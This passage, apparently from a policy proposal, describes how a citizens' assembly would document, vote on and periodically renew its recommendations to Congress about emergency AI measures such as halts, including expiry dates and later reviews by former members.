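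For each measure, the assembly would write a short document stating the danger that justifies it, who may order it, how long it may last, how many false alarms members would tolerate, and what review must follow. It would also record the vote on each point and the minority's reasons. Congress would have 90 days to put the recommendations into a bill or explain in writing why it rejected them.

If the assembly reported by October 1, 2027, its advice could expire on October 1, 2029, and a new assembly with different members would start work six months before the advice expired. About 20 former members could meet once a year to check whether hospitals, banks or power companies had come to depend on AI much more than the assembly had assumed. They could also call for an early review after any emergency order, when people would know what harm a halt had done them.
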